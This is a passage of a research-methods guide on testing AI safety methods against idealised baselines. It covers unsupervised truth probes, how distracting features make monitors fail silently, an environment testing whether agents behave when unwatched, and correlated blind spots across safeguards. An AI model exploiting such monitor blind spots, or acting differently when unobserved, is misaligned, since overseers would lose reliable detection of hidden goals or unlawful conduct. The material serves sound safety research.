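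The way Anthropic reports the result for deception makes the difference look larger. Anthropic compares the best method from each of several agent runs, which closed 85% of the gap on average, with all the proposals of six human researchers, which closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. If that means 20 percentage points, the best human proposal closed about 65% of the gap. If it means a relative 20%, the figure is about 71%. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was therefore about 14 to 20 points, compared with the 65-point difference between the averages.

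In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If the ceiling were the released model instead of a perfect score, the same result would be 65/72, or 90%. Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose its best attempt, so Petri was no longer a held-out test and both figures are probably somewhat too high.

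## Finding truthful answers without labels on clean, balanced datasets

Unsupervised elicitation aims to get a language model to report what it takes to be true without using any labels, unlike weak-to-strong training, which uses flawed ones. It is meant for questions where nobody can supply reliable answers. A model may contain the relevant knowledge and still answer falsely, because training rewards it for imitating human writing or pleasing human raters, and both the writers and the raters can be wrong.

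Researchers usually compare these methods with an idealised ceiling, a model or probe given correct labels. The usual benchmarks are also idealised, because about half of the statements are true, truth is the most prominent feature, and every question has an answer. These conditions help a method even if it never sees a label.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains an activation probe in four steps:

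1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. This removes the most obvious difference between them, which is the last word.
4. Train the probe to give each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), while keeping the following loss as low as possible across all questions.

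loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, because the probabilities of two opposite answers should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put nonsensical answers at the start of the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its accuracy with CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

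The loss treats the two answers symmetrically, so a finished probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which requires labels. A user who guessed wrong would turn 85% accuracy into 15%. Burns and colleagues also described a way to settle this without labels, at least in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, one must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and whichever group that statement falls into is the false one.

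### Learning from the model's own answers, or from easy questions

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting uses the model's outputs instead of its activations. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tests a version in which the model first answers each question without any examples. The researchers use some of these answers to build prompts with eight worked examples, collect a second set of answers, and use those in prompts with 128 examples. Some of the labels are wrong, but the examples still help the model work out the task.

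They developed it while studying internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that needs more compute, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. When Wen and colleagues trained a Llama model to judge solutions to GSM8K maths problems, it reached 77.0% accuracy with ICM's labels and 78.1% with correct ones.

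That ceiling came from only 2,560 training examples. Shrivastava and colleagues found that using more than ten times as many correct labels raised it by about 10 points. Extra unlabelled data improved their simple unsupervised methods less or not at all, and sometimes made them collapse. They did not test ICM with that much data, so its near-perfect result may hold only for small training sets.

The ICM study's comparison with CCS is biased in the opposite direction, in favour of CCS. Wen and colleagues used test accuracy to choose both the best layer for CCS and the better of its two possible readings. CCS still scored only 67.0% on GSM8K, so ICM's 10-point lead is a conservative estimate of its advantage.

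If developers have reliable labels for easier questions, they can instead train on those and hope the model generalises to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that this closed 70–100% of the gap between an untrained model and an oracle model trained on hard questions, although performance may decline when the hard questions are much harder than the easy ones. Easy-to-hard training is a deployable baseline for unsupervised methods wherever suitable easy questions exist.

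### What the usual benchmarks assume

Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. This also helped their baseline, in which they adjusted the models' direct answers to be half one label and half the other, raising average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. If only 1% of statements were false, the same adjustment would still label half of them false, and at least 49% of the labels would be wrong.

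Building a clean, balanced dataset requires labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) acknowledges this about its own pairs of true and false statements, since whoever wrote them had to know which were true. The standard version of GSM8K in the study by Canavan and colleagues has one right and one wrong solution for each problem, and selecting these requires an answer key.

CCS has to assume that truth is the most prominent feature because it has no other way to single it out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero.

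They then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the resulting probes detected the added word instead. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the model's activations contained the right answer.

### Testing without the ideal conditions

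Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lack one of the three ideal conditions, using less contrived features than "Banana".

| Condition removed | Data | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is most prominent | GSM8K with a distracting feature | Pick the correct solution of two |
| Truth is most prominent | LIAR, political statements from a fact-checking site | Judge whether a statement is accurate |
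| Truth is most prominent | Civil Comments, comments from news sites | Detect one kind of offensive content when another is present |
| Half of the examples are good | GSM8K, with 0% to 100% correct solutions in training | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones |
| Half of the examples are good | Ctrl-Z, sequences of ten computer commands, 50%, 99% or 100% safe in training | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
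| Every question has an answer | GSM8K mixed with political opinions | Be confident about maths and unsure about politics |

They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had only basic pretraining, and required the models to judge immediately between true and false. Besides CCS and bootstrapped prompting, they tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements claiming that one number is larger than another. As ceilings, they used probes trained on correct labels and prompts containing correctly labelled examples.

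### A professor's opinion

In one version of GSM8K, the prompt adds a professor's opinion of the answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model.

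The professor in this test is right half the time. A real expert would be right more often, which would make the failure harder to notice. If an expert is right about 90 questions out of 100, a probe that tracks the expert's opinion scores 90% and looks better than one that tracks the truth with 85% accuracy. But the first probe is wrong about all ten questions that the expert gets wrong, where unsupervised elicitation would be most useful.

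The same problem arose with features that the researchers had not added. On LIAR, they asked whether statements were factually correct, but nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On Civil Comments, they asked about sexual explicitness, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. In both cases, the prompt stated which feature to look for.

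Prominent features also make the baseline of asking the model directly less accurate. Results on clean data therefore overstate the accuracy of all these methods, but not necessarily one method's advantage over another.

### Training data with few or no bad examples

A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. This is a problem for CCS because of the averages it subtracts in the third step. Suppose correctness shifts a "Yes" activation by +t if the claim is correct and by −t if it is not, and let c be the share of correct claims. The average shift is (2c − 1)t, so after subtraction

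correct claim: t − (2c − 1)t = 2(1 − c)t

incorrect claim: −t − (2c − 1)t = −2ct

With balanced data, these are +t and −t, a clear difference. If every claim is correct, the first line is zero and the training data contain no variation due to truth. The variance due to truth is 4c(1 − c)t², so with 99% correct claims it is only about 4% of its balanced value, and another feature can easily become more prominent.

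Under this simple model, the methods should do as badly when every claim is incorrect as when every claim is correct. On GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers.

The results on Ctrl-Z were worse. With 99% or 100% safe training examples, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the larger model. With the smaller model, that probe scored 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. The probe never uses the Ctrl-Z training data, so their balance doesn't affect its score. Balanced data therefore overstate the advantage of CCS over easy-to-hard training by as much as CCS's score drops on imbalanced data.

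Scores on Ctrl-Z were already low with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog version of the study, attributes this partly to other prominent features, such as length. A flaw in the dataset could also make scores too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a method could score better by recognising that model's style.

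### Questions without a factual answer

"The right to bear arms should be recognised" is a political opinion that nobody can mark as correct or incorrect. A good method should give it a middling score and save its extreme scores for claims it can judge. Canavan and colleagues measured this by mixing equal parts of maths and political claims and calculating how much of the variation in scores came from within the maths:

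relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

G is the set of scores on GSM8K and P is the set of scores on political opinions. The result is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores are all close to the average GSM8K score.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, a score of 60% means that the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the maths scores. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct, and a developer who saw only its good maths results would have no warning of this.

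Some other methods' low scores may reflect the dataset more than the methods. CCS largely learned to distinguish maths from politics, which widens the gap between the two averages and so lowers relative confidence. Canavan and colleagues accept that this mixture of topics is unrealistic. The probe trained on correct labels did well, but the researchers had marked which claims were opinions by giving them a target of 0.5.

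### Two proposed remedies

The first remedy combined many probes, in the hope that at least some would detect the truth. The researchers took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and gave each a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the others. The second remedy added labels from easy questions, either by training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels or by giving more weight to probes that did well on them.

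Neither remedy was reliable. On LIAR, only combinations of PCA directions gave answers that did not follow political leaning more than accuracy, but these combinations failed on Civil Comments. An older remedy, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average from its activations. It made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

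Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or any method that fine-tunes the model. The fine-tuned ICM models that came so close to the ceiling on clean data have therefore not been tested on these datasets, and they might perform better. The researchers also suggest using rough predicted labels to rebalance the training data, but those labels could also reflect the wrong feature.

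### Labels used to set up the probes

All the probes read the layer where CCS performed best on unmodified GSM8K. The researchers could identify that layer only by knowing which solutions were correct. This choice can greatly affect results, since Wen and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varied significantly between layers.

A developer could make the same choice for Ctrl-Z, because GSM8K is a different task with a public answer key. In the GSM8K tests, the choice probably makes the score on clean data too high, like other settings chosen with hidden labels. It could also exaggerate the drop in score when the professor's opinion is added, because another layer might have scored lower on clean data but been less sensitive to that opinion.

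The researchers also used test labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", keeping whichever gave the higher AUROC. The easy-to-hard probe did not require test labels for this, so its lead on Ctrl-Z with the larger model is a conservative estimate. The unsupervised probes performed poorly even with this advantage, which strengthens the study's main finding.

### Why a failure would be silent

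Researchers could see these failures because they had correct labels for the test questions. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for situations where nobody has those labels. The training loss can't replace them, because a probe that detects the wrong feature can have a perfect loss. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are correct. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, so both may have picked up the same wrong feature.

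A developer who doesn't know any of the answers can still add a distracting feature at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and check whether the predictions follow it. This works only for features the developer thinks of. Farquhar and colleagues expect more advanced methods to remain vulnerable to a subtler feature, other people's beliefs. Language models need to represent these beliefs to predict what people write, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

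Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Suppose a company runs a probe over its AI agents' work and finds nothing suspicious. This could be because the agents behaved lawfully or because the probe had learned to measure the length of their reports.

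## How to run and report a comparison with an idealised baseline

Before anyone relies on a method, researchers who have correct answers should use them to measure how much the method depends on ideal conditions. The eight steps below are one way to do this, with the same invented example used throughout.

A team wants to fine-tune a chatbot on past conversations, some of which contain harmful advice. An automatic classifier flags the conversations that look harmful. The existing approach, filtering, deletes the flagged conversations and trains the chatbot on the rest. The team's new method also trains on the rest, but uses the flagged conversations as examples of what not to say. The score is the percentage of test requests that the chatbot handles well, by refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. In the team's draft paper, the original chatbot scores 70, filtering 76 and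 the new method 92, which the team calls a 16-point improvement over filtering.

### 1. Tabulate what each condition knows

Ideal information can enter a comparison during training or tuning, when researchers choose a final version, or when the model answers the test questions. A table with a row for each condition shows clearly where they differ.

| Condition | Training | Tuning | Choosing a version | Testing |
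|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | None | None | Only one | Request only |
| Filter | Classifier's labels | Default settings | Only one | Request only |
| New method | Correct labels | Best of 40 settings on 400 expert-checked conversations | Best of five on the test set | Request only |

The new method had an advantage in three of the four columns. Tuning on the 400 checked conversations is realistic, because a developer could pay experts to check that many, but the filter should have had access to them too. If a reader can't fill in such a table from a paper and its appendices, the researchers probably skipped this step.

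### 2. Name the deployable baseline and tune it equally

The team first checks whether the filter is the right deployable baseline. The original chatbot scores 74 with a plain safety instruction added to its prompt, below the filter's 76, so the filter is the stronger candidate. The team then gives the filter the same 40 tuning attempts, including different thresholds for flagging a conversation. Its score rises to 83, and the new method's lead shrinks from 16 points to 9.

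Tuning can account for nearly all of a reported gain. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, retested a change to weight decay, which slightly shrinks a network's parameters during training. When both versions used the same settings, the standard version needed 1.52 times as much computation to reach the same result. After Xin tuned each version separately, the standard version needed only 1.03 times as much. The best settings also changed with the size of the model, so tuning at one size and reusing those settings at others would have distorted the comparison again.

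But tuning doesn't explain every gain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AI agents that improved on 20 published scientific models. The original researchers had searched for good settings for seven of the models, tuned three on validation data and used fixed settings for the other ten. When the agents could adjust only the existing settings, they achieved a small fraction of their usual improvement. A paper that describes a careful search for its own method's settings but "standard" settings for the baseline needs a similar check of how much of its gain comes from tuning.

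### 3. Run all four pairings

The 9-point lead still comes from comparing a method trained on correct labels with a filter that uses the classifier's labels. The team therefore runs both with each set of labels, retuning them each time.

| | Filter, correct labels (86) | Filter, classifier's labels (83) |
|---|---|---|
| New method, correct labels (92) | +6 | +9 |
| New method, classifier's labels (79) | −7 | −4 |

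A developer would get the −4 result. Without the correct labels, the new method loses 13 points and the filter loses only 3, because the filter just removes a helpful conversation that the classifier flags by mistake, while the new method trains the chatbot not to give that kind of help.

Papers that skip this step typically give the method's score with correct labels but not with labels that a developer could obtain.

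### 4. Vary the errors, then use a real classifier

The team randomly flips a growing share of the correct labels to find out how accurate a classifier would have to be for the new method to outperform the baseline. Two sets of labels aren't enough to show this.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 92 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 80 |
| Filter | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 | 82 |

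The ranking reverses when 15% of labels are wrong at random. The team's classifier mislabels 10% of conversations, so the new method should lead by 2 points based on these results. With the real classifier, it trails by 4 points. The classifier flags almost any conversation that mentions medicines, so the new method teaches the chatbot to avoid the whole subject. Random mistakes do much less harm because they are spread over many subjects.

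Plesner and colleagues trained with both artificial errors and a real checker, but always scored the results with error-free tests. If they had scored the results with the flawed checker instead, answers that exploited its mistakes would have counted as successes.

Researchers should also test false rejections and false acceptances separately. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of maths answers in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model produced 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Error rates can also change as the model in training improves. In another study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Researchers should therefore measure the classifier's errors again on the finished model's outputs.

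Mistakes in the test labels can also distort the measured gap. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) points out that if a fraction ε of a test's labelled comparisons are reversed at random, the measured gap shrinks on average to 1 − 2ε of its true size. With 10% reversed, a 10-point gap would look like 8 points. Errors that depend on the score could instead make the gap look larger.

A claim of robustness that rests only on random flips suggests that researchers stopped halfway through this step.

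### 5. Give a trivial method the same oracle

Some of a method's score may come from having correct labels, whatever the method does with them. The team tests this by training the chatbot in the ordinary way on 500 conversations chosen at random from those labelled "harmless". With correct labels, ordinary training scores 84, a gain of 14 points over the original chatbot, compared with 22 for the new method. With the classifier's labels, ordinary training scores 81, 2 points more than the new method.

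Blind guessing serves the same purpose when an oracle decides whether a model should revise its answer. A method that always gives the most common answer is also a useful comparison. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tested how often systems that choose support for students matched a rule based on each student's final result, which no deployed system could have. Some systems matched the rule more than 99% of the time, but two weeks into the course, always choosing the most common action matched it 91.8% of the time. A score of 93% closes 15% of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement, while 99% closes 88%. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without a trivial method's score for comparison.

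### 6. Match data and computation

Deleting the flagged conversations leaves the filtered chatbot with a fifth less training text, while the new method uses 50% more computation because it trains further on those conversations. A developer who chose the filter could use the same resources, so the team replaces the deleted conversations with new ones that the labels being tested mark as harmless, and trains the filtered chatbot for longer. The filter's score rises by one point at every error rate, to 87 with correct labels and 84 with the classifier's. The ranking now flips at 12.5% random errors instead of 15%.

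Two methods can use the same number of training examples and still differ greatly in cost. Han and colleagues also trained models not to agree with users' wrong answers. Each run of their method cost about $17 and took 16 hours, while each run of the imitation training they compared it with cost about $1.50 and took 25 minutes. They acknowledge that their method used more computation. Imitation training might not have improved with a larger budget, but only a run with that budget could show whether it would. If researchers don't report training costs, readers can't tell whether they matched them across methods.

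### 7. Select on one dataset and report on another

The team chose the best of five versions of its method using the same test requests that produced the 92. That score may partly reflect luck or features of those particular requests. The team therefore fixes every choice before testing on requests from a different chatbot service. With correct labels, the new method scores 90 and the filter 86. With the classifier's labels, the new method scores 76 and the filter 81.

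A new sample from the same source would remove the luck but keep any peculiarities of that source. For example, Wen and colleagues ran AI agents whose best idea did much worse on coding than on the chat task where the agents had developed it. If the team looks at the second dataset, changes the method and tests it there again, that dataset becomes validation data and the team needs a third. Papers that skip testing on a separate dataset often take their headline score from the same graph that shows the method improving during development.

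### 8. Report raw scores, seeds and intervals

The team makes five training runs for each condition. Each run of the new method shares its random seed with a run of the filter, so the team can subtract one score from the other. With the classifier's labels, the differences are −6, −4, −3, −6 and −6. Their average is −5 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so the 95% interval is

−5 ± 2.78 × 1.41/√5 = −5 ± 1.8

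where 2.78 is the multiplier for five runs.

| Labels | New method | Filter | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 86 | +4 | +2.8 to +5.2 |
| Classifier's | 76 | 81 | −5 | −6.8 to −3.2 |

These intervals cover variation between training runs, but not between datasets or classifiers. Five runs may also be too few to reveal an occasional failure. If a third of all runs go wrong, the chance that every run in a sample looks fine is 30% with three runs, 13% with five, and less than 2% with ten.

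A normalised score can hide most of this table. If the floor is the original chatbot's score of 68 on the new requests and the ceiling is the filter's score with correct labels, the new method closes 122% of the gap with correct labels. With the classifier's labels, the new method closes 44% and the filter closes 72%. All three figures are accurate, but a paper that reported only the first would make the method look better than perfect filtering.

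Even a consistent difference may be too small to matter. In Xin's study, the changed weight decay did better in all four pairs of runs at the smallest model size, and the interval for the difference was 0.0018 to 0.0034. Xin had decided in advance that a difference below 0.002 would not matter in practice. Because the interval extends below that threshold, Xin describes the advantage as consistent rather than large.

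The invented results support this claim: "With correct labels, the new method scores 4 points higher than a tuned filter given the same data and computation, but with our classifier's labels it scores 5 points lower." A developer with this classifier should use the filter.

### Wording the claim

The condition should appear in the same sentence as the number, including in the abstract, because many people will read only the abstract. Each claim in the left-hand column below could come from the team's results.

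| Overstated claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|
| "Our method tolerates labels that are 10% wrong." | "Our method led the filter by 1 point when we flipped 10% of labels at random, but trailed by 5 with a classifier that mislabelled 10%." |
| "Our method closes 122% of the safety gap." | "With correct labels, our method scored 90, the filter 86 and the original chatbot 68. With our classifier's labels, our method scored 76 and the filter 81." |
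| "Training on flagged conversations does not work." | "Training on flagged conversations beat filtering when the labels were correct, but not with our classifier, which wrongly flagged many medical conversations." |

The last claim overstates a failure. It could persuade other researchers to abandon a method that might work with a better classifier.

Claims about speed need the same care. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that "1.4 times faster" is a ratio of the resources two methods need to reach a target. Researchers choose which resource to measure (such as time, training steps or text), what level of performance to set as the target, and whether to tune the baseline. The claim can be valid under any of these choices, but it applies only to the ones they made.

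### An oracle labelled as not deployable

Han and colleagues give a good example of how to disclose an idealised baseline. Their "Teacher Cheat Oracle" is a model with the relevant safety fact pasted into its instructions. They print the added instructions, explain why nobody would have the matching fact outside the experiment, and state what the oracle is for. They also warn readers not to treat it as a method comparable to the two kinds of training, and its name makes it hard to mistake for a product.

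The oracle is less useful as a measure of what the model already knew. Pasting in a fact also helps a model that never knew it, so the oracle's score may overstate that knowledge. Han and colleagues could have checked this by asking the model about each fact directly. The oracle's score may also be too low to serve as a ceiling. Its instructions tell the model not to refuse, but the scoring rules count a refusal as a pass, so a trained model could outscore the oracle by refusing more often.

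The oracle's results appear only as curves in an appendix, without numbers, so it is hard to calculate how much of the gap each kind of training closed. The experiment also lacks a version of the oracle that could be deployed. The pasted text contains both the fact and an instruction to include safety information in the answer. Any developer could use a general instruction of that kind without the fact, and testing it would have required one more evaluation per model and no training.

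In the safety-fact experiments, Han and colleagues' method used a learning rate 20 times as high for two of the models as for the third, while imitation training used one rate for all three. If they tuned only their own method to each model, that could also explain part of its lead.

Their experiments on jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, show why raw scores are worth reporting. The average success rate of attacks on the imitation-trained models is 13% in the abstract and 5% in the main text. The results table gives 16.9%, 12.0% and 0%, which average 9.6%.

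### False alarms tested, missed dangers not

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* is a good example of a different kind of disclosure. It lists the ways in which the danger warnings that its method, EPO-Safe, uses are idealised, and then tests the method with false alarms added. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, average performance across five simulated environments fell by only 15%.

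The method lost most of its advantage, which that average does not show. In three environments, EPO-Safe with accurate warnings beat the best baseline that received no warnings. The table gives the true safety scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with typical scores for the baselines.

| Environment | Best baseline | EPO-Safe, accurate warnings | EPO-Safe, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects (avoid irreversible moves) | 38 | 43 | 35 |
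| Off Switch (allow interruption) | 38 | 42 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor (behave when unwatched) | 17 | 41 | 17 |

With false alarms, EPO-Safe kept its lead only in Off Switch. In the other two environments, it did no better than an agent with no warnings. The 15% figure comes from dividing each score by the score with accurate warnings, so it measures the fall in performance rather than the fall in advantage. It also depends on which reference score the paper uses. The score of 41 for Absent Supervisor was the best of three runs in the main experiment, and the median was 25. Using the median would reduce the average fall to about 10%, but EPO-Safe would still lose its lead in two of the three environments.

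One baseline agent learned from reward alone. It was always told "No safety warnings", even after a dangerous step, and then asked to analyse the warnings. It therefore received false reassurance rather than no safety information, which may have contributed to the paper's finding that reflecting on reward made this agent less safe.

The paper leaves missed dangers to future work and suggests that they would do more harm than false alarms. Dropping warnings at random would be an easy first test, though probably a lenient one. If the monitor missed half of all dangerous steps at random, an agent that made the same dangerous move once in each of nine episodes would still have a 99.8% chance of getting at least one warning. But if the monitor could not recognise that kind of danger, the agent would never be warned about it.

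Checking only one kind of error can reverse a result. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studies systems that turn questions into database queries and abstain when unsure. An AI rechecked the answers that an automatic test had rejected, but not those it had accepted. The comparison between two versions of one system reversed, which the paper attributes to this one-sided check.

### When several results share an assumption

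Developers rarely judge a system safe from one experiment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. An overall safety assessment uses the papers to estimate the probability that this is true. If the papers are independent, together they make a strong case. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong, the error affects all of them, and an assessment that treated them as independent will be overconfident. This can happen even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

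Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme cases for ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the safeguards fail independently, and 10% if they always fail together.

A small overlap is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose a company has a data filter, a monitor for use during training and another for deployment, and each misses 10% of harmful cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1% of cases. But suppose the company built all three from the same labelled examples, which omit a kind of harm that makes up 2% of cases, so that all three miss it every time. Even if their other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

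0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times the first estimate, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot could not bring it below 2%. Testing each safeguard with correct labels, or with labels flipped at random, would not reveal the problem. The three studies could each be sound and still share an idealised assumption that fails in deployment.

Real checkers are not fully independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. More judges may therefore add little evidence.

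An assessor can use the table of what each condition knows to group results by the ideal information they rely on. Recalculating the assessment without one group shows how much it depends on that group's shared assumption. This won't find every connection between results. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some will be unknown and that new ones can appear suddenly, for instance when a more capable system learns to defeat a technique that several studies relied on. Dung and Mai add that a weaker safeguard can be more valuable than a stronger one if it fails in different circumstances.

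### Cost, and where a small team should start

The hypothetical comparison needs nearly 200 training runs, and 160 of them are for tuning, with 40 attempts for each of two methods on each of two sets of labels. Using 10 attempts instead of 40 would cut the total to about 75. Giving both methods the same number of tuning attempts matters more than giving them many, although very few attempts can favour the method with fewer settings to adjust.

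Xin's study shows that one researcher with a single modest graphics processor can complete 81 runs on small models. Xin worked in stages, using six runs to check that the reported effect existed before using 39 more to search for the best settings. To save computing time, Xin ran several seeds only at the smallest model size. This limits the conclusions, because the finding that the remaining advantage grows with model size rests on single runs at the two larger sizes.

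A small team should start with the table of the information available in each condition, which requires no computing, and then run the trivial methods, which require little. It should then train the new method once with correct labels and compare it with a tuned baseline that uses realistic ones. As long as correct labels help the new method, this is the most favourable of the four pairings for it, so the team can stop if it clearly loses.

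If the method wins, the team should spend most of the remaining budget on running both methods with a real classifier's labels, using several seeds and a dataset not used in development. It can test the full range of artificial errors later. If the budget doesn't cover even the realistic comparison, the team can still publish the ideal one, provided the abstract states that the labels were correct and that nobody has yet tested the method without correct labels.
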